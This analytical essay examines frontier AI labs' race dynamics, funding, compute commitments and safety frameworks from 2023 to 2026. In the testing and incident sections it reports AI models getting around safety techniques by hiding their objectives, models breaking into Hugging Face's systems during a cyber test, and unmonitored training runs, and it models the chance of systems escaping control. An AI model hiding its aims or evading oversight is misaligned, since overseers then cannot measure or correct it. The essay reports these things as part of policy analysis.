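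On the other reading, worried people race anyway, because they think a rival's victory would be worse or they trust their own caution too much. Fortune (2026) describes a theory among AI labs that no rival will behave as responsibly as they will, so they should get there first. A leader's public estimate of the overall risk can then hide the most important mistake, which is underestimating the risk if their own lab wins. Suppose each of five equally strong labs thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if it wins the race and 30 per cent if anyone else does. Each lab has a one in five chance of winning, so it puts the overall risk at 25 per cent, an estimate a worried person might give. If the real figure is 30 per cent whoever wins, each lab underestimates the overall risk by only 5 points but the risk from its own victory by 25 points.

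Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He wants Anthropic to set an example that competitors will copy, though he admits that leading also speeds up the field. He opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

He also says that careful developers can make the risk "very small". This could explain how someone who gives a 25 per cent chance of disaster can run a lab with a clear conscience. But it also makes his confidence in Anthropic's methods more important than the 25 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

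A lab's leader can also judge the danger accurately and still add to it. Suppose five equal labs together create a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. One lab could take a shortcut that raises the total to 21 per cent but also raises its own chance of winning, if there is no catastrophe, from 20 to 30 per cent. The shortcut is worth taking even if the lab's leader thinks the gap between losing the race and a catastrophe is seven times the gap between winning and losing. If all five labs take the shortcut, the danger rises to 25 per cent and each lab's chance of winning returns to 20 per cent. Each then has much the same reason to take another shortcut, and after four such rounds the danger is 40 per cent.

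Shortcuts could accumulate faster when labs disagree about the danger, because a lab that sees no harm in them may take several at once. The others may then feel that one more of their own makes little difference.

Matthew Barnett, in a discussion of Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, doubts that labs are caught in such a trap. He argues that their founders and staff already have a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe, because they would die in it like everyone else. Much of the benefit, such as new medicines, would also reach people who did not win the race. He thinks labs move quickly because they disagree with their critics about the size of the benefits and risks. If he is right, beliefs matter more than competitive pressure, so it is important to know whose beliefs attract investment.

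However, facing the same risk of death as everyone else does not make a founder take other people's deaths into account. Great wealth and fame may be worth a 10 per cent chance of dying to the founder, who would be imposing the same chance on billions of people who get much less in return.

One way to test Barnett's view is to see whether labs ask for rules that would slow all of them down. Only leaders who felt trapped at the current pace would have a reason to. During the debate in 2025, one participant said he knew of no such lobbying. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of some of the other largest AI companies joined him, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. If they meant it, this supports the idea that competitive pressure makes at least some labs go faster than their leaders would like.

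### What the speakers have to gain

Lab leaders often have a reason to talk about both the promise and the danger of AI. In September 2026 Altman gave Axios two interviews four days apart. In the first he warned about the next models, and in the second he said there had never been a better time to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* comments that OpenAI needs people to believe both messages.

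A forecast of early AGI can help a lab raise money. A warning about AI's dangers can too, because it suggests that the lab's product is very powerful. Critics also say that labs want regulation that would protect them from new competitors. When Hubinger gave his estimate of the chance of extinction a few weeks before Anthropic listed its shares, some people called it fear marketing.

Talk of danger has helped with fundraising and can help with recruitment. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that in 2015 executives could raise tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a threat to the world, because some funders sincerely believed it. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why.

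If warnings were only a sales technique, people should stop giving them when they no longer benefit. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation. His account of his own fears is therefore more credible than that of an employee with shares to sell, but it is less useful as evidence of what the people who stayed believe.

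Warnings can also be bad for business. In September 2026, a senator responded to them by proposing a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would destroy much of what investors in AI labs hope to own. A leader who only wanted to raise the share price would take a considerable risk by talking about extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the published estimates are too low. They compare a lab leader to a builder who has never built a bridge but says there is at most a 20 per cent chance of problems. To them, such a number sounds like what people say when they can't deny a risk but don't want to cause alarm. They also doubt that everyone who quotes such numbers feels how serious they are. Structural engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously in fifty years, and they would not calmly open one with a 10 per cent chance of killing somebody.

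Some critics judge leaders' beliefs by what those leaders are willing to give up. In November 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short for someone who has warned of serious dangers. Amodei calls it a first small step. A leader might offer only two weeks because he did not believe his own warnings, or because he believed them completely but expected competitors to use any longer delay to overtake him.

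## Who has raised and committed the most money, 2023 to 2026

Unlike a leader's forecast, a signed contract for compute commits a company to spend money. Contracts and share sales therefore offer another way to compare how much AI companies expect from the technology. The comparison is difficult because some developers have to persuade investors, while others can spend the profits of older businesses.

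The first group includes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. It also includes two smaller labs that raised money before they had anything to sell: Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati.

| Company | Capital raised | Compute commitments | Revenue | Source of funds |
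|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6.6bn (October 2024), $40bn (March 2025), $122bn (March 2026) | About $1.4tn over eight years (November 2025) | $5.7bn (Q1 2026), about $10bn (Q3 2026) | Investors and suppliers |
| Anthropic | $141bn by mid-2026, then $118bn (November 2026) | About $800bn (October 2026) | $4.6bn (2025), $17.0bn (Q3 2026) | Investors and suppliers |
| xAI | $6bn (May 2024), $6bn (December 2024), $20bn (January 2026) | Builds its own data centres | $107m (Q3 2025) | Investors and lenders, then SpaceX |
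| Safe Superintelligence | $1bn (September 2024), $2bn (April 2025) | Not public | None when it raised the money | Investors |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2bn (July 2025) | Not public | None when it raised the money | Investors |

The Anthropic figures are the most reliable, because the company had to publish accounts before it sold shares to the public. Parekh (2026) summarises them in *AI*. OpenAI had not made its accounts public, so its figures come from reports of varying quality. Your AI Reference (2026) gives the March 2026 round, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* relays first-quarter revenue from The Information, and The Next Web reported the third quarter. The xAI revenue figure comes from Bloomberg and predates the company's merger with SpaceX in February 2026.

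Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for most of their AI work themselves. Their annual reports show how quickly their capital spending has grown, though some of it has nothing to do with AI:

| Company | Capital spending in 2023 | Capital spending in 2025 | Latest figure in early 2026 | Revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $32bn | $91bn | Up to $185bn planned for 2026 | $403bn |
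| Meta | $28bn | $72bn | Up to $135bn planned for 2026 | $201bn |
| Microsoft (years to June) | $32bn | $88bn | $37.5bn in one quarter | $282bn |

Even these companies have begun to borrow. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* finds that AI spending by the five largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest data centres, is growing faster than their earnings and spare cash. Some of the debt does not appear in their accounts. For example, The Capitol Forum describes a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana that Meta uses but does not formally own, because a separate company holds the building and the loans.

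Which company won depends on the measure. OpenAI and Anthropic raised the most from investors, but Alphabet, which did not have to convince anyone that AGI was close, planned to spend more in 2026 alone than OpenAI raised in the three rounds above.

### The order Anthropic did not place

Amodei uses the term "cone of uncertainty" for the widening range of revenue a lab might have by the time its data centres are ready. In February 2026, he gave the example of a hypothetical lab that goes bankrupt after ordering $1 trillion of compute a year.

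Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports that a slowdown from tenfold to fivefold annual growth would have the same result. Amodei therefore accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers. He accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending without understanding the risk. He also said Anthropic was buying about as much compute as the biggest companies, so he was cautious relative to an enormous forecast.

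Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. In 2026 it was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and, according to Anthropic, $17.0 billion in the third. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, or 11 times the 2025 figure, and the tenfold trend that Amodei refused to rely on will have lasted at least one more year.

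But growth slowed during that year. Revenue rose by 47 per cent between the second and third quarters. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue would multiply by about 4.6 each year, slightly less than the fivefold growth in Amodei's warning, and reach about $280 billion in 2027. An order for $1 trillion of compute that year would still ruin the company.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic ordered too little for 2026. In May it agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX, whose AI division competes with it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with the first machines available in May and June 2026, according to SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes. A lab with enough compute would have little reason to pay a rival $15 billion a year for chips it could use almost immediately. Forlini reports that by October the SpaceX deals had grown to as much as $120.5 billion.

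This suggests a shortage but does not prove that Anthropic turned customers away. The slower third quarter does not prove it either, because it has other explanations. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI released a good one.

Anthropic's May contract with SpaceX also shows how a buyer can shade its bid without ordering less. The contract is worth $45 billion over three years, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic's revenue collapsed, it could leave after paying about $3.75 billion for the notice period. In exchange, Anthropic accepts the risk that SpaceX will want the chips back.

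### How much Anthropic has committed

When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, journalists and analysts read the same document and produced very different totals:

| Count by | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn | At least $475bn | Cloud computing from major partners |
| Forlini | $542bn–$567bn | $417bn of capacity starting in 2026–27, plus capacity starting in 2028–31 |
| Kahn | Up to $750bn | Cloud computing and leases on chips |
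| Mowshowitz and Parekh | About $800bn | Compute commitments of all kinds |

The amended prospectus in November reported purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion. The order of labs ranked by the size of their commitments could therefore change with the definition of a commitment.

The amount that a lab cannot cancel is more useful than the total for judging financial strain. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in seven contracts, of which Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent, or $441 billion. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic's customers were contractually bound to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. The amount Anthropic could not cancel was therefore about 40 times what its customers had committed to spend.

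Anthropic can afford the first of these payments. Its initial public offering in November (its first sale of shares to the public) was the largest on record. Anthropic (2026) reports that the offering raised $93.5 billion, of which it received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders received the rest. Seven of its suppliers and partners, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price.

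The company already had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. It owed $70.7 billion due within a year, and its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. It could therefore pay for a year of compute even if it stopped growing.

The later payments depend on growth. If the other $830 billion came due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $83 billion a year, slightly more than its current revenue. Over five years, it would owe $166 billion a year, about two and a half times its current revenue. By Amodei's own rule, the five-year schedule would be cautious only if he thought revenue had at most a one in ten chance of staying below that level.

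### Caution and boldness compared

OpenAI committed more relative to its revenue than Anthropic did. In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years and expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. The commitments were about 70 times that revenue. Anthropic's $800 billion of commitments in October 2026 were about 12 times its annualised revenue.

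OpenAI later scaled back its plans. In February 2026 CNBC reported that it was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending over the five years to 2030. The earlier figure was $1.4 trillion over eight years. If the spending is spread evenly, the annual amount fell by about a third, from $175 billion to $120 billion.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. In the third quarter it took in about $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, while Anthropic took in $17.0 billion and made a small adjusted profit.

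Anthropic, the more cautious company, has done better so far. Waiting also let it raise money by selling a smaller share of the company. In September 2025, when investors valued it at $183 billion, selling $65 billion of new shares would have given the buyers about 26 per cent of the company. In May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money, buyers received less than 7 per cent for the same sum.

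But this comparison covers only one year, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's bold compute orders were a bad decision or bad luck. OpenAI may earn less for reasons unrelated to those orders, such as its many nonpaying users. Its early contracts could still prove valuable if compute becomes scarce. And if Anthropic's revenue had only doubled in 2026, its spending would have looked reckless too.

The two companies have also become more alike. OpenAI's $600 billion target and Anthropic's commitments are each about 12 times the company's annualised revenue, although Anthropic's contracts run for much longer. A lab can bid cautiously one year and boldly the next, so labelling either company simply cautious or bold would leave out much of what happened.

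### Why expecting AGI soon is not the same as bidding high

Amodei has some of the shortest timelines in the industry, yet he refused to place the largest order, partly because he expects a delay between very capable AI and the revenue from it. But companies that agree about both the timelines and the delay can still place very different orders.

Suppose an AI company earns $2 of revenue from every $1 of compute its customers use, close to Anthropic's ratio in the second quarter of 2026. It makes $1 of profit on each dollar of compute they use and loses $1 on each dollar they don't. If the company could survive any loss, it should keep ordering until the chance of using the next dollar's worth falls to 50 per cent, which means ordering enough to meet its median forecast of demand. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide each morning how many newspapers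 to buy.

Suppose two companies both think demand has a 50 per cent chance of exceeding $100 billion and a 90 per cent chance of exceeding $40 billion. One is a rich cloud company, and it orders $100 billion. The other is a lab that might not survive a bad year, so it follows Anthropic's 10th-percentile rule and orders $40 billion.

If the cloud company can rent out unused machines for half of what they cost, it loses only 50 cents on each dollar spent on machines it doesn't use. It should then keep ordering until the chance of using the next dollar's worth falls to one in three, which takes its order above $100 billion. If the lab becomes more hopeful and raises all its forecasts by half, its order rises from $40 billion to $60 billion. That is still less than the cloud company's order, even though the cloud company expects less from AI.

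Meta can use chips to choose which posts and adverts to show people even if AGI never arrives. A company that is sceptical about AGI but has a use like this for its chips might sensibly outspend a lab that believes AGI is two years away. We can therefore infer companies' beliefs from the size of their chip orders only when comparing companies with similar finances and similar uses for spare compute.

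### How companies over-invest without any mistake

In *The AI investment race*, the economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul sets out the BIS model mentioned earlier, which explains how AI companies could spend too much even if they all forecast correctly.

As in other contests, each firm counts the revenue it takes from its rivals as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from it.

As a simpler example, suppose the industry's total revenue is 20 times the square root of the total invested, with both in billions of dollars. An investment of $100 billion brings in $200 billion. A single owner would stop there, because each extra dollar invested would bring in less than a dollar.

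Suppose two companies share revenue in proportion to what they invest. If each has invested $50 billion, either one could gain $1.50 in revenue by investing another dollar, with $1 coming from a larger market and 50 cents from its rival. Both therefore keep investing until each has spent $112.5 billion. Total investment reaches $225 billion and total revenue rises to $300 billion, but their combined profit falls from $100 billion to $75 billion. Even though both companies understand this, neither can do better by investing less on its own.

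A firm that orders first may get a head start, so firms commit money before they know how much customers will pay. The paper finds that this rush makes a bust more likely.

If AI disappoints and revenue in the example falls by half, each company receives $75 billion after investing $112.5 billion, and loses $37.5 billion. If each had invested only $50 billion, both would have broken even. A company that had borrowed $90 billion could not repay it out of $75 billion and would have to sell its chips. Its rival would probably be selling too, and few other buyers want such specialised equipment, so the price would fall sharply. In the BIS model, the losses from these forced sales grow with the amount of debt.

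**Circular financing.** Some suppliers buy shares in labs, which then commit to buying the suppliers' chips or computing power. If a lab fails, its suppliers lose a customer and the value of their shares in it, and may then be unable to pay other firms. One paper finds that failure spreads more easily through a network with a few firms at its centre.

Rungcharoenkitkul fits the model to company accounts and disclosed deals. In the baseline estimate, investment is about 1.5 times what would be best for society. The five largest hyperscalers are set to spend $1 trillion or more in 2025 and 2026. If the estimate applied to that spending, about a third of it would be excessive.

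The ratio rises to about three when demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall. Extra capacity then mostly pushes prices down, so the industry gains little from it, but each firm can still use it to take customers from the others. In the two-company example, suppose quadrupling investment raises revenue by only 41 per cent instead of doubling it, and that a single owner would still invest $100 billion. The two rivals would then invest $339 billion between them. Only the direction of the change is comparable with the BIS result, because the BIS measures what is best for society rather than for the companies.

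The BIS also uses the model to compare two scenarios for total spending of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. In one, AI delivers all the revenue that firms hope for. In the other, AI is half as productive, some partnerships dissolve and firms have to sell assets to repay debt. In that case, the industry could lose money overall.

None of these results depends on a firm being too optimistic. If labs also overestimate demand, they will invest even more than the model predicts.

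### Suppliers that fund their customers

Circular financing also makes it harder to tell who is optimistic. According to Inter Capital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon would invest $20 billion of the new money only if Anthropic reached certain milestones.

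Suppose a supplier pays $10 billion for shares in an AI lab that it thinks are worth $7 billion. If the lab then spends the $10 billion on the supplier's computing power, and half of that is profit, the supplier gains $5 billion on the sale and loses $3 billion on the shares. It comes out $2 billion ahead, provided the lab would not have bought the computing power anyway. An investment fund that also valued the shares at $7 billion would pay no more than that, so the supplier would outbid it without being more optimistic about the lab.

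Suppliers and partners provided about 22 per cent of the money Anthropic received at the November offering. They paid the same price as the public, so their purchases did not obviously inflate that price, but they did give Anthropic more money than the public offering alone would have raised.

Even if Anthropic spent all $33 billion of Amazon's investment on Amazon's cloud, it would still need at least $67 billion from customers or other investors to meet its promise. The deal is therefore only partly a case of the same money going round in a circle, as critics sometimes describe such deals. The more serious danger is that Amazon's sales and the value of its Anthropic shares would fall together, just when Amazon needed money. The BIS adds that companies disclose few details of such deals, and that some may have pledged the same asset to several lenders.

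### Whether demand can justify the spending

People who think AI is a bubble usually point to the size of the commitments, while their opponents point to revenue. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar it earned. By the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents, as Parekh reports, and it made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters covered by the prospectus. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to about 11,900.

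The prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, which is weak evidence of a bubble. About $72.4 billion of the loss came from loans that investors could convert into Anthropic shares. As the company became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record a larger obligation to those investors. That increase involved no cash payment, and Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash over the same period.

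Anthropic also uses much of its compute to develop new models. Serving customers cost it $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, while its total compute bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone. If demand fell, Anthropic could in principle cut research to save money, or use those chips to serve customers more cheaply. That would weaken its position in the race, but the option to do so makes bankruptcy less likely than the commitments suggest.

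Evidence also suggests that customers benefit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, notes that studies of individual tasks consistently find time savings of 20 to 50 per cent. Businesses that save this much time have a reason to keep paying.

Demand is strong today, but it may not grow fast enough. Anthropic expects its own growth to slow. About 80 per cent of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and many can leave at short notice. If several labs have spare capacity at the same time, they may cut prices to fill it. Anthropic warns of this risk in its prospectus.

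Some of the demand may also depend on the boom. Lichtenberg reports an estimate that AI companies receive 87 per cent of all venture capital. Many of these companies buy computing power or access to models from the larger labs. If investors stopped funding them, the labs would lose customers even if AI worked as well as before.

Investors disagree. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged in *Financing the AI boom* that the danger to the wider economy looked moderate, but noted that share prices had risen much further than prices in debt markets seemed to justify. Lenders pay more attention to failure because they only get their money back with interest if AI succeeds, while shareholders' gains have no limit. The gap also fits Miller's argument that the most optimistic investors set the price of shares. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the first trades,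 then stood about 45 per cent above it on December 4, according to Fortune. Such large, rapid price changes suggest that nobody knows precisely what the company is worth.

### What would show that optimists win the capital

To test whether the most optimistic firm wins the capital, researchers would need records of what founders believed before they asked for money, including founders who failed to get any. Private budgets and dated plans would be the best evidence, especially if they included separate estimates of what AGI would be worth, when it would arrive, how likely the founder was to build it, and how dangerous it would be.

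The researchers would then have to compare founders of similar ability. Investors in Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, neither of which had a product, may have been paying for a forecast or for the founders' experience leading important work at OpenAI. A fair comparison would need equally experienced founders who asked the same investors for money but made more modest forecasts. The many small AI companies that approached investors between 2023 and 2026 might provide enough cases if venture capital firms opened their records of rejected proposals.

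The six largest developers cannot replace such a sample, because only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI relied mainly on outside money. With three companies, chance alone would make the order by optimism exactly match the order by money raised one time in six. The three are also not independent, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, Musk helped found OpenAI before founding xAI, and some suppliers have invested in more than one of them.

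Testing for the winner's curse would also require knowing what the prize turned out to be worth. Researchers who studied oil leases could add up the value of the oil and subtract what each company had paid. No one can do this yet for the AI companies, because Anthropic's contracts run until 2045, OpenAI's shares do not yet trade on a stock exchange, and xAI's results are now mixed with those of a rocket company. Today's share prices can't be used instead, because they are forecasts by the same investors whose optimism is in question.

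## How AI companies have treated safety under competition

It may take years to learn whether any AI company overpaid, but outsiders can already see some of what these companies do about safety. The companies publish rules for dangerous models, decide when to release those models, and sometimes lose staff who disagree. Their reasons are harder to see, since a lab might shorten a safety test because its leaders see little danger, because a rival is about to launch, or because it needs the sales.

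### Rules that depend on rivals

The largest labs publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the lab would then take. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself a way to relax its framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

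Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 70 per cent. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 75 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. If every lab had this rule, one careless release could lead the others to lower their safeguards to just above the careless lab's level, much as the laxest competitor sets the risk for everyone in Polborn's model. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI itself decides whether a change meets that condition.

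Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised a policy that had originally committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that promises to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (reported by PC Gamer).

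Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors at the frontier can show strong safety | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | To try hard to match it, without necessarily delaying |
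| A careless competitor is close | Only to "strongly consider" a pause |

The first two promises apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or that are dramatically speeding up AI progress.

The policy therefore makes Anthropic more careful when it has a comfortable lead, as the competitive pressure explanation predicts. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals race ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it changed its rule because of what it expected rivals to do.

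The promise to pause may have been dropped for other reasons. A lab that never meant to pause could use its rivals as an excuse for dropping the promise. Anthropic also says that fixed lists of precautions proved too rigid for models nobody had built yet, which could be true even without competition. Financial strain is a less likely cause, since Amodei explained that same month why Anthropic had not ordered more compute.

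The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and it allows outside reviewers to publish their disagreements with those reports, apart from confidential details. But Anthropic describes its published safety goals as targets to grade itself against and "not hard commitments".

Google has also changed its wording. In February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", but the same passage in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer says this. Google may still take other companies into account when it decides whether people could misuse a model. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if equally capable public models have few safeguards.

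This reasoning works better for misuse than for alignment risk. Suppose an unguarded model already gives criminals a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A second model with the same abilities might raise the chance only to 5.2 per cent, because most of the criminals could have used the first. But if two labs each build a system with a separate 5 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 10 per cent. Google seems to recognise the difference, since it does not list rivals' models among its reasons for accepting the risk of releasing a model that could automate AI research.

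The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause even if their competitors do not. Competitive pressure explains this better than financial strain or leaders' views of the danger, because the four companies moved in the same direction despite differing on both. Google and Meta can pay for AI from other profits, so they are under less financial strain than OpenAI, and the leaders of the four companies disagree widely about how dangerous AI is.

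### Shorter tests and harder tests

In 2025 critics accused OpenAI of shortening its safety testing and releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*. OpenAI said it changed its methods because it now improved models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and its tests had to keep up. It was building automated tests to do this and said experts would continue to make slower, deeper checks.

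Faster testing can be as thorough as slower testing, since a computer might run overnight a set of questions that took a team two months to ask by hand. However, automated tests cover only the problems their designers thought of, and a team with two months has time to follow up on something odd. The number of days spent testing would therefore be a poor measure of a lab's care unless we also knew who did the testing, whether they had the final model, and whether the lab changed anything because of what they found.

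A lab can also have good reasons to test less often. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum gap between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter gap had forced its teams to run frequent tests instead of thorough ones. Google fully assesses a new model before its first external release but repeats the assessment for later versions only if they have changed substantially. If Google released small updates every week, its average testing time per release would fall even if it were just as careful.

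Researchers could compare releases by the same lab to judge whether competitive pressure or better methods, such as automation, shortened testing. If the lab tested similar models for eight weeks when no rival was close and for two weeks when a rival was about to launch, pressure would be the likely cause. If testing time fell steadily regardless of what rivals were doing, automation would be more likely.

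Testing has also become harder. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the policy researcher Samuel Hammond, who points out that the evaluation group METR could not measure how well models work alone beyond about 13 hours. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". A lab could therefore learn less from the same amount of testing time than it did a year earlier.

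### Holding back a dangerous model

In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without human guidance. This level of ability is Critical under OpenAI's framework.

OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that this may be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

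The slowdown did not last long. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards before release. It had released the model broadly by September 29, when it added to the launch safety report (OpenAI, 2026). The broad release came at most 53 days after the company first suspected the danger and at most 28 days after confirming it.

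Senator Bernie Sanders reminded OpenAI that it had promised in 2025 to halt development at the Critical level until strong safeguards were in place. OpenAI can reply that it built those safeguards. Outsiders can't easily judge whether a few weeks were enough, and OpenAI's leaders had the final say.

OpenAI's pause shows that a lab can slow down in a race even while losing money. But a public accident had just embarrassed the company, so the pause does not show what it would have done if the problem had stayed private. OpenAI said the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

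The incident also revealed that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and left some training runs in which models could use tools unmonitored. It might have done this to save compute, to save time, or because it underestimated the risk. Only the last reason would support the selection explanation.

OpenAI now monitors much more of this work, and estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it monitors. At that rate, a lab with $6 billion to spend could do $5 billion of monitored work, while a rival that skipped monitoring could do $6 billion. This gives every lab a reason to want its competitors to monitor their models too.

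It is unclear whether OpenAI has enough people assigned to catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed those risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic also restricted access to a powerful model, Mythos, instead of selling it to everyone. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software, including in almost every major operating system and browser, and could write programs to exploit them. In June, Anthropic released a version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds.

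A company that cared only about the next quarter's sales would probably not have withheld its best product. However, limiting who can buy a model does not stop the company from using it to build the next one. It may even help the company keep its lead, because rivals have less chance to study the model. Restricted release is therefore better evidence that a company cares about misuse than that it is willing to slow the race.

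### The people who leave

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over AI safety, spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. More than 100 people gathered to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which a lab uses AI models to build more capable successors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months. Some of them argue that it has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

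Amodei answers that Anthropic sets an example for other labs and has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also reports moving dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others to follow. This is a substantial sacrifice for a company in a race, since many of these staff had been building its models.

People who resign from a lab may be more worried than most of their colleagues, so their leaving can lower the average level of concern there. Suppose ten safety researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5, 10, 15 per cent and so on up to 50, for an average of 27.5 per cent. If the two most worried resign, the average among the others falls to 22.5 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. The lab would then hear fewer objections to its next release.

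A cautious lab could become less cautious as it grew because the people who objected most had left. This kind of selection does not depend on investors. Hiring can have the opposite effect if worried people join a lab to make it safer. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to ask the same staff about risk every year, including those who later left.

### Whether the best-funded labs score worse

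If the capital went to the labs that cared least about danger, the best-funded labs should have poor safety records. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies in the summer of 2026. Five of those companies also appear in the comparison of funding:

| Company | Overall grade | Score (4.3 is the highest possible) | Grade for existential safety | Main source of money |
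|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Investors and suppliers |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Investors and suppliers |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Alphabet's other businesses |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Its own profits |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | Investors and lenders, then SpaceX |

Anthropic and OpenAI raised the most from investors and scored highest. xAI raised much less and scored far lower. Google DeepMind and Meta did not have to win over the most optimistic investors, yet they scored lower than Anthropic and OpenAI. This counts against a simple version of the selection explanation.

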